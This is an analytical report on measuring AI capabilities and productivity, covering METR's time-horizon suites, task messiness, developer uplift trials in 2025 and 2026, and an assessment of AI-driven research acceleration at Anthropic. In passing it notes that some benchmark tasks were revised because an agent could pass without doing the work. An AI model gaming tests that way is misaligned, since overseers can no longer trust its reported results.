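Messiness can also affect people and AI differently. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of research papers. They gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the name of the report containing the answer from the question. The human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact name in the question, which differed slightly from the name of the file, and guessed when it found nothing. Without the name, it searched more widely.

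Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner half to compare the pace of progress. Models did worse on the messier half, but on tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. The researchers found no sign that progress was levelling off on the messier tasks.

Equal percentage-point gains in success rate can correspond to different growth in horizons. Suppose, using invented figures, that success rose from 55% to 95% on clean tasks and from 20% to 60% on messy ones. With the slope of 0.6 per doubling used earlier, these 40-point gains correspond to about four and a half doublings of the clean horizon but only about three of the messy one. The comparison makes a complete standstill on messy work unlikely, but moderately slower progress could have gone unnoticed.

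### Present usefulness and future dates

Critics of the horizon trend stress how far performance drops on messy work, while METR points out that performance on such work has been improving about as fast as on cleaner work. The drop matters more to a company deciding whether to hand over a job today, because the company needs to know the success rate on the whole job, including the parts that no test checks. Epoch AI makes the critics' point by noting that people still spend a lot of time writing emails, even though most take less than an hour to write and the best model at the time had a one-hour horizon.

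For dates, the pace matters more. As with a stricter success threshold, a horizon that is shorter by a constant factor but doubles equally fast only delays each date by a fixed amount:

delay = log₂(k) × D

where k is the factor and D is the doubling time. The table uses the long-run doubling time of 207 days and the faster pace of 2025.

| Horizon on messy work | Delay at 207 days per doubling | Delay at 3.5 months per doubling |
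| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 times shorter | 1.6 years | 10 months |
| 100 times shorter | 3.8 years | 1.9 years |
| 1,000 times shorter | 5.7 years | 2.9 years |

The sevenfold drop that METR found for Sonnet 4.5 would therefore push a forecast date back by a year or two at most, which is not enough to turn short timelines into long ones.

The larger factors are still plausible, though. On its page about current horizons, METR says it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If agents have short horizons on some necessary part of AI research, that part could delay full automation for years after they have mastered the rest. Suppose a team spends 60% of its working time on clean tasks and 40% on messy ones. An AI that did all the clean tasks instantly would make the team at most 2.5 times as fast, and any further gain would require speeding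 up the messy tasks.

Some AI research may not need mergeable code. A researcher may run an experiment once and throw the script away, so missing documentation would hardly matter. Errors in core functionality would still be a serious problem, because a script with a hidden error can produce a believable result. The August reviewers found such an error in one of the four submissions that had passed the tests.

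### How messy were the messiest tasks?

No task in the 2025 suite scored above 8 for messiness, whereas Kwa and colleagues put writing a good research paper at 9 to 15. The "messier half" is therefore messy only compared with other benchmark tasks. None of the tasks required the agent to work with another agent, and very few penalized a single mistake. Short tasks with high messiness scores were also rare, so the comparison on tasks under an hour mostly involves mildly messy ones.

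The similar pace of progress on the less messy and messier halves of the tasks is some evidence about still messier work, because if progress were much slower there, a slight slowdown might be expected in the messier half. But difficulties may compound. An agent may cope with either an unclear goal or an answer it cannot test, yet fail when it faces both. Kwa and colleagues did not rule out that progress is meaningfully slower on the work that automating software engineering would require.

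Neither the merge studies nor the messiness comparison measured the pace of progress on work like research, which combines vague goals with results that only an expert can assess. The merge studies replaced the automatic score with human judgement, but their tasks were still well-defined issues in well-documented projects. The messiness comparison used more varied tasks but still scored them automatically. METR began to address this gap with the judgement tasks it introduced in November 2026.

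## The follow-up productivity studies of 2025 and 2026

METR's first trial covered AI tools from February to June 2025. Over the rest of that year, many open-source developers moved on to agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR started a second trial in August 2025 to see how the effect of AI was changing, but it did not trust the results because so many developers by then disliked working without AI.

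### The second trial

Fifty-seven developers, with a median of 10 years' experience, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial. The 47 new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR assigned and timed tasks as in the first trial, but paid $50 an hour instead of $150.

| Group | Developers | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
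| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new recruits | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group. Both end at +9%, so a slowdown as large as the original 19% would be surprising. The gap between the two groups is only about one standard error, which chance could easily produce. If the first trial's explanations were right, the new recruits' smaller and newer projects should have suited AI better, but their estimated saving was smaller than the other group's.

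Some of the swing from +19% to −18% probably reflects fast progress in the tools, but the second figure comes from the 10 developers who agreed to return, at a third of the pay. The LessWrong post *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimates how much the first trial's result might have varied if other researchers had repeated it with different people and methods. Repeated trials in economics often disagree by more than their confidence intervals would suggest. If AI trials vary as much, the average effect of early-2025 tools could have been anything from a 55% cut in working time to a 193% increase, with a 72% probability of a slowdown. A second trial could then have found a speed-up even if the tools had not improved, though this is less of a concern for the returning developers, who had also taken part in the first trial.

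### Why METR did not trust the data

The main problem was that the developers who expected the most from AI were the most likely to be missing from the study. More developers than before said they did not want to do half of their work without AI, even when METR paid them to work on tasks of their own choosing. One developer from the first trial was torn between wanting to help and liking AI too much to give it up. The pay cut probably made this selection problem worse, though METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the bigger cause.

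Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR in a survey that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Another avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

Developers can hide a speed-up from a trial by withholding the tasks that AI helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI cuts the time to 95 minutes on six of them and to 40 minutes on the other four, reducing the total from 1,000 minutes to 730, a saving of 27%. If the developer withholds all four of the tasks that suit AI best, the measured saving will be 5%. If the developer withholds only two of them, it will be 19%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it happens after the developer has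 chosen which tasks to submit. Collecting more tasks in the same way doesn't correct it either.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI on them, and one finished none of his no-AI tasks. If developers give up on the tasks that are slowest by hand, the average time for the remaining no-AI tasks will be too low, which again hides any speed-up from AI.

Agents also made it hard to measure how long a task took, because developers often did unrelated work while an agent was running. Someone who spends five minutes writing instructions, an hour on other work and ten minutes checking the result could report 15 minutes or 75. METR judged this problem less severe than the missing people and tasks, but it undermines the outcome the trial was supposed to measure.

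METR concluded that its estimates were probably lower bounds on the true speed-up. It thought the selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that minority probably included the heaviest users of AI. Based on conversations with participants, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it called the trial's data only very weak evidence about how much more.

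Developers may have withheld some tasks from the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant writes that he didn't submit tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also left out large, open-ended new projects, where he thought AI might have helped more. One person's account can't show how common this was, but it suggests the original slowdown may be somewhat overstated.

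At least one bias may instead exaggerate the measured gain. *cyborg evals*, another LessWrong post, raises the same concern as Nate Rush, that people used to AI have become slower without it. Developers also told METR that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, which could distort the times in either direction. The estimates are probably too low, but they may not be strict lower bounds.

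### How much could the missing tasks hide?

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) searched METR's published data for variation that might show how much the selection mattered. Across the whole sample, TFD estimated that AI reduced completion time by 6%. Averaging METR's two group estimates, weighted by precision, gives almost the same figure, with a rough interval from a 16% reduction to a 5% increase.

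TFD then separated the tasks on which developers had predicted, before random assignment, that AI would save at least an hour. The estimated saving was 12% on those tasks and 5% on the rest. For individual developers, the largest estimated saving was 25%. This fits METR's account, since the tasks that developers expected AI to help with most are the ones they would be most likely to withhold.

But TFD reported no margins of error and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference. The gap between 5% and 12% is therefore weak evidence that developers could tell which tasks suited AI.

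TFD also tried a rough scenario in which half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and the missing ones resembled those that had gained most from AI. This gave a time saving of about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured large speed-ups and did not present the result as a corrected estimate. Assuming that half were missing is also generous, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld at least one task, not the share of tasks withheld. However, the scenario also assumes that the missing tasks gained no more from AI than the best cases in the data. A task that really took two hours with AI and 20 without would be a 90% saving, far outside that range.

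### Two misreadings of the update

The estimates in METR's February 2026 update pointed towards a speed-up, but some people took the update as confirmation of the slowdown found in the first trial. The blog post *AI Makes Developers 19% Slower* (2026) attributes the 19% slowdown, and the developers' belief that they were 20% faster, to research METR published in February 2026. Both numbers come from the first trial, and the update repeated the 19% only for comparison.

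*METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrects people who claimed that the new research had shown an 18% productivity boost, pointing out that METR considered the data too compromised to produce reliable results. The 18% also applies to only 10 of the 57 developers, and its interval includes a slowdown of up to 9%. A single figure for everyone in the trial would be close to TFD's 6%, which has the same selection problems.

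### Estimates from transcripts

METR listed several other ways to study productivity. It could run shorter trials with higher pay, or assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. The second design would prevent developers from holding back tasks from the no-AI condition, but even more people might refuse to join. METR also considered methods that did not require anyone to give up AI.

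In February, METR (2026) tried to estimate time savings from 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions that seven of its staff had produced in January. GPT-5 read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts without AI. METR divided that estimate by the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. The estimated savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

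METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive its staff became. People use Claude Code where they expect it to help, so the records leave out the rest of their day. If someone works four times as fast for half of the day and at normal speed for the other half, the overall factor is 2.5. GPT-5's time estimates also tended to be longer than people's in the 34 cases where METR could compare them. If a person spent ten minutes reading the agent's code without typing, METR would have counted none of that time, although reviewing AI output was one of the main demands on developers' time in the first trial.

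The employee with the largest time savings ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. METR took this as a sign that trials in which people do one task at a time may underestimate how much AI helps them. But the comparison depends heavily on one person, and the additional tasks may have been less valuable.

### Why a large speed-up can add less value

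AI changes which tasks people choose, so there is more than one way to define "uplift", the gain from working with AI. A note by METR (2026) distinguishes three. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people do the work they would have done before they had AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster they do the work they choose now that they have it. Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth. If people know where AI helps and divide their time to get the most value, then:

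uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

METR gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The same work now takes six hours, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or 33%. The engineer uses the two spare hours to write four more pull requests. Without AI, the new set of tasks would take 12 hours, so the uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or 50%. The uplift in value is between the two. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

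The three measures move further apart as AI gets better at some tasks and not others. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document still takes an hour, the gains in METR's model are 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. METR calls tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick "Cadillac tasks". In one check of its own staff's work, such tasks made up about 47% of the time one person's completed work would have taken without AI.

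The ordering depends on people judging accurately where AI helps, but the developers in the first trial misjudged its average effect. Someone who keeps using AI on unsuitable tasks could produce less value than before, even if a few of their tasks go much faster.

### What people report about their own gains

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately how AI had affected the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast. METR asked about value in three ways, including how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI and how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have needed as a replacement. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR also asked one of the questions about past and future dates, and the medians were 1.3 times for March 2025,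 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

The survey is better evidence about what technical workers believe than about their productivity. METR found respondents partly through its staff's contacts and through GitHub, academic directories and X. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more willing to finish a long survey. Both figures in the apparent rise from 1.3 to 2 times come from the same 2026 survey, so respondents had to remember what their work had been like a year earlier.

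METR checked whether people answered consistently. Their answers to different questions about value were moderately correlated, and METR removed only 10 people for poor-quality responses, though consistent answers can still be wrong. The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because an employer receives much of the benefit of an employee's extra work.

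METR looked more closely at the seven people who gave at least two answers of ten times or more. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain in value. It was somewhat suspicious of another two. It thought a fifth had agents doing an impressive amount of work, but that this had probably raised quantity more than value.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier gap between what developers believed and what was measured, and so gave more accurate answers. But they may have overcorrected, or their work may benefit less from AI.

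The first trial gives a rough idea of how far off such answers could be. Its developers believed they were 1.25 times as fast with AI but were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's range of 1.4 to 2 times by the same factor would give 0.9 to 1.3 times. There is no good reason to expect the same error a year later, with different people and a question about value. But an error that large is possible, so the survey can't establish even a 50% gain.

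### Fable 5 against Opus 4.6

METR's latest attempt avoids the two main selection problems by giving every participant AI and the same task. In the pilot, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to speed up a script for fine-tuning, or further training, an existing model. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 from February 2026 or Fable 5 from June, and allowed everyone up to eight hours of active working time. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

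The pilot compared two models without testing how much Opus 4.6 helped, so it does not measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. METR published the result as a research note, a format that gets less review than its main research.

A time ratio can also make a modest lead look large, because early improvements to a slow script are usually easier to find than later ones. If each group's progress had grown with the square root of the hours worked, the Fable 5 group would have been only about 35% ahead at any moment, despite reaching each level 1.8 times as fast. The task was also well suited to AI agents, because anyone can check the result by timing the script. But it is real AI engineering, which makes it more relevant to automated research than most earlier productivity trials. At least on work of this kind, a few months of model progress seem to have saved people a lot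 of time.

A study of everyday coding found much less difference between models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 was released, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Most of the Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 11 percentage points lower on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Having Fable 5 raised the share of their pull requests merged within a week by only 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

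The share of pull requests merged within a week could hardly have risen much, because it was already about 93% before Fable 5 came out. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from this part of the study, the developers who wrote them had merged 95% themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. Merging on these projects is therefore weak evidence that the code was good. Many of the developers also made limited use of Fable 5, and only 27% of their pull requests named it after access returned.

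The number of pull requests is more informative. The Fable 5 users opened 5.0 a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before the release and 5.2 afterwards. Hua also looked at six upgrades to other Claude models in 2026 and found that, in the week after an upgrade, developers who switched had 2.4% more pull requests merged than those who did not, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. If better models were making people nearly twice as fast at everything, and they spent the time saved on more of the same work, the increase should have been much larger. Developers may instead have taken on harder jobs or finished earlier, and a week is a short time to change how one works. Hua's results and the pilot are compatible if a new model helps a lot on some tasks but adds little at first to the amount of code people finish.

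Most of Hua's developers were approving their own code, so the study could not detect delays in code review, which matter in companies. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms, using differences in when the firms adopted AI coding tools. Both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but output did not rise to match. With agents, reviews took longer and attracted more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. Because time saved by one programmer can become work for another, these studies of individuals don't show how much faster a company's research is moving. METR assessed that separately in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

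## Longer and wider task suites, July 2025 to November 2026

METR struggled to find people willing to work without AI in its productivity trials, and its horizon measurements ran short of tasks that the newest models could not do. An older concern was that nearly all of the horizon tasks were in software. METR addressed that concern first, in July 2025.

### Horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks without running a full set of new experiments. The benchmarks included GPQA Diamond (science questions), MATH and a mock version of the AIME (maths contests), LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), and OSWorld and WebArena, in which an agent operates a computer or a website. METR also looked at data on Tesla's self-driving software.

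Kwa and colleagues had a pass or a fail for every run, but most public benchmarks report little more than an overall percentage. METR kept the same S-shaped curve and added a term for lucky guesses:

P(success) = c + (1 − c) × σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here c is the chance of guessing correctly, such as one quarter on a question with four options. If a benchmark had separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks, METR estimated the horizon h and the slope β from those scores. If it had only an overall score, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and searched for the horizon that would produce that score.

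Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take 15 minutes, one hour and four hours, and guessing doesn't help. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a four-hour horizon would solve 92%, 77% and 50% of them, or 73% overall, so METR would convert a score of 73% into a four-hour horizon. If success actually fell twice as steeply with task length, the same score would mean a horizon of about 2.8 hours. METR found that the shortcut overstated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini in this way on LiveCodeBench.

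The human times were also rough. Thomas Kwa timed himself on MATH questions, and for the mock AIME he estimated how students should divide three hours among 15 questions. But on METR's own suite, the shortcut's results were usually within 25% of the full method's.

Horizons for science questions, maths contests and programming ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. The horizon on METR's own suite had doubled about every four months since 2024, in the middle of that range. Horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at four months each, computer use was nearly two years behind. Clumsy tools may explain part of the gap, since OSWorld attributes 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. However, agents also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a page's underlying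 code.

Tesla's software improved most slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR used a different method for Tesla because the time between failures is a natural measure for a car. Across all the domains, METR found none where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

These results make it unlikely that the fast growth came from some peculiarity of METR's tasks, but they are much weaker evidence about work that has no benchmark. METR noted that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and that people may build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, barely appear in the data. Computer use was the only domain with very short horizons, so METR could not tell whether lagging skills usually catch up.

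### When longer tasks are not harder

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. So METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length divided the odds of success by less than 1.28.

Video benchmarks failed this test. On Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline gives a 50% horizon of over 1,000 minutes, which would be an odd measure of the model's ability. METR suspected that questions about long videos take about as many steps to answer as questions about short ones. It then ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which records how much of each video is relevant to the answer. The length of the relevant part also had no clear effect on success.

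Price was no better as a proxy for difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, o1 did not do significantly worse on higher-paying jobs. This surprised METR because the work seems similar to its own tasks.

On GPQA Diamond, weaker models did worse on longer questions, but the best models did nearly as well on long questions as on short ones. METR therefore could not measure the best models' horizons reliably.

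Some research skills may resemble video questions more than programming. Choosing the more promising of two experiments might take a scientist ten minutes and still be harder for a model than a day of coding. For such skills, a longer horizon would not show how close AI is to matching people.

### How TH1.1 changed the growth rate

METR released TH1.1 in January 2026, mainly to measure the strongest models better. It added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR generally removed or revised tasks because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or an agent could easily pass without doing the work.

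METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It did not retest any model from before 2023, so the long-run figure for TH1.1 is partly based on the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

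The recent trend became steeper because older models' horizons fell and newer ones' rose. The original GPT-4 went from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while GPT-5 went from 2.3 to 3.6 hours. METR also switched its testing software to Inspect, but this had a fairly small effect. On the old tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes with the old software and 270 minutes with Inspect.

METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The two suites share most of their tasks, yet the new post-2023 doubling time is barely within the old estimate's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. A one-month difference between two published doubling times may therefore reflect the choice of tasks as much as any change in AI progress.

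### Running out of hard tasks

The additional long tasks at first reduced the uncertainty in METR's estimates. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate on the old suite to 2.3 times on TH1.1. The interval was wide again when METR then tested Claude Opus 4.6, with a corrected horizon of about 12 hours and a range from about 5 to 66 hours.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR employee, explains that the suite had few tasks left that Opus 4.6 couldn't solve. Of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably.

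Having few long tasks makes it hard to distinguish a high horizon from a very high one. Suppose all 31 long tasks in TH1.1 took 16 hours. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 12-hour horizon would solve 44% of them on average, and a model with a 24-hour horizon 59%. If a model either always or never solves a given task, the standard error with 31 tasks is about 9 percentage points, so doubling the horizon would change the score by less than two standard errors. Running each task more times would not help much, because repeated runs usually have the same result.

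The human completion times are another source of error, since most of those for the long tasks are estimates. Across the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian put the share of tasks with times set by experts at 29%. If experts tend to overestimate how long the long tasks take, the measured horizons of all the strongest models would be too long.

*How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the best horizons were between one and four hours, the earlier suite had only 14 tasks with human times in that range, and argues that nobody should draw large conclusions about AGI timelines from them. Shorter and longer tasks also affect the fitted curve, so the horizons did not depend on those 14 alone. But one extra success among the 14 raises the success rate in that range by 7 percentage points, which is a good reason to ignore small differences between models.

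On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR also put a notice on the page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with TH1.1. The suite could show that Mythos Preview was very strong, but not how far its horizon extended beyond 16 hours. The page listed no horizons for some other recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Timothy B. Lee had warned in April, in the subtitle of *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026), that the chart might soon be obsolete.

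Other evidence suggested that the true horizons for some work were much longer. The METR employee's post mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or ported a huge game to another platform, jobs that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the measured horizons suggested. But the jobs were unusually well specified, and people chose to publicise them, so they are poor evidence about a typical month-long task.

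METR could not make long tasks by joining short ones together. It counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A long task has to be something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

Timing people on such tasks is also expensive. METR paid $50 to $100 an hour in 2025, and about half of attempts failed. At those rates, three successful attempts at a 40-hour task could require 240 hours and cost $12,000 to $24,000 before bonuses. A hundred tasks could cost over $2 million. Relying on estimates is understandable at those prices, but it makes the human times least certain for tasks about as long as the newest models' horizons.

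### TH2 and the working week

Kinniment and colleagues published the replacement, TH2, in November 2026. It includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. METR estimated most of the human completion times instead of measuring them.

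*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main results as The Information reported them. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about a working week.

The new doubling time is about 110 days, between TH1.1's figures of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. TH2 therefore supports the faster recent trend but does not show further acceleration. METR's headline doubling time in March 2025 was seven months, so horizons have grown about twice as fast as it first reported. Both news reports instead say the original chart showed a doubling roughly every four months, which was the possible faster pace in 2024.

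The level also roughly matches the recent trend. Opus 4.6, released in February, had a 12-hour horizon, and a 40-hour week is 1.7 doublings beyond that, or a little over six months at the new pace. On the original 207-day trend, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, the horizon would have reached 40 hours in early 2028. Comparing horizons from different suites is risky, but only a large error would remove a lead of more than a year.

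If every week-long task takes people half as long as METR estimated, the newest horizons are about 20 hours, and a true 40-hour horizon is one doubling, or 3.6 months, further away. An error that grows with task length would also affect the pace. If the estimates are correct for one-hour tasks but twice too long for 40-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between, the doubling time rises from 3.6 months to 4.4. That is still much shorter than the seven months of the slower trend, but the difference is enough to make a forecast of a particular year wrong.

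Paying several people to finish even a few of the week-long tasks would help to show how far off the estimates are.

As another check, Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting how hard each task is for AI against how long it takes humans whenever someone publishes horizons from a longer suite. For TH2, this plot would show whether week-long tasks are much harder for models than day-long ones.

### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

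METR added two tasks that depend on judgement, of a kind that automating AI research would require.

In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs. The researchers found none of them useful for their own work. But METR rated newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than being good enough for METR to use.

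The task is a realistic sample of research work. A useful evaluation has to measure something that matters, offer no easy way to cheat and stay informative as models improve. But METR's staff are judging whether a proposal suits their own needs, and a model might fail, as a new employee might, because it knows less than they do about what they have already tried.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a task of this kind in September, when it tested Opus 5.5 before release. METR (2026) describes five tasks in that evaluation, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and a dataset called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA).

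*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) explains how LMCA works. Experts can often agree on whether a particular objection to utilitarianism is good, even though nobody can look up whether utilitarianism is correct. The dataset has 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities including how central its target is to the position, how successfully it attacks that target and whether its claims are correct. They also gave an overall rating.

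One position claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, because the premise only reports what someone believes. Claude Opus 4 wrongly gave it 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness. The experts gave top or nearly top marks to a different critique, which says that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, since all of her beliefs include her moral ones.

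One of the two scoring methods compares pairs of critiques of the same position. A model that ranks a pair in the wrong order gets a penalty equal to the difference between the expert's ratings, so the penalty is 0.7 for reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.2, and 0.1 for reversing critiques rated 0.5 and 0.4.

The score still measures agreement with particular people. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that some subjectivity remains. A model might also score well for the wrong reasons, because the researchers' long critiques are almost always strong and the model-written ones are disproportionately weak. This second flaw would inflate models' scores, so it can't explain why they fell short of people in METR's test.

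The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. He co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, a well-known counterpoint to forecasts of very fast AI progress, and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

The results do not establish Faisal's conclusion that AI is improving "far slower" at work without checkable answers. They show that models perform worse on two such tasks, but two are too few to estimate a growth rate, and whether the year's progress on evaluation design was fast or slow depends on how far apart METR's grades are. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish because it is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

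### Does training on checkable tasks carry over?

Much of AI companies' recent progress in coding and maths has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that succeed. This works well when a program can check the answer immediately. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and may take years to confirm. If training on checkable tasks also improves judgement, TH2's doubling time is a reasonable guide to the automation of research. If it doesn't, horizons could reach a month or a year while people still have to decide what the AI should work on.

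The evidence so far is mixed. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that sped up were concentrated in programming and maths. Progress did not speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, a benchmark whose set-up AI companies have not focused on in recent training. This would fit with the gains carrying over poorly to other kinds of task, but Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

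Cooper and colleagues found that models with greater general ability also judged philosophical arguments better, which suggests that some of the general improvement carries over to judgement. But letting a model reason at length before answering, which helps a lot in maths, did not typically improve its ratings. Those experiments used models from 2025, and Opus 5.5's better evaluation designs show that judgement has improved since. The cause is unknown, but Anthropic may have trained on similar work directly, with people or other models grading the results.

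In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real office tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, even though the six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, a combination of many benchmarks. Similarly, OpenAI reported in the week of METR's update that its models did worse on tasks its own employees assigned than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite.

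## Measurements of research work inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Forecasters would rather observe the pace of research at the companies that build the strongest models directly than infer it from task suites and productivity trials. In the autumn of 2026, figures from inside three of those companies became public. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. OpenAI published success rates for agents on its own researchers' tasks, and Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up.

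### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

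METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, so under the central estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast as before. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

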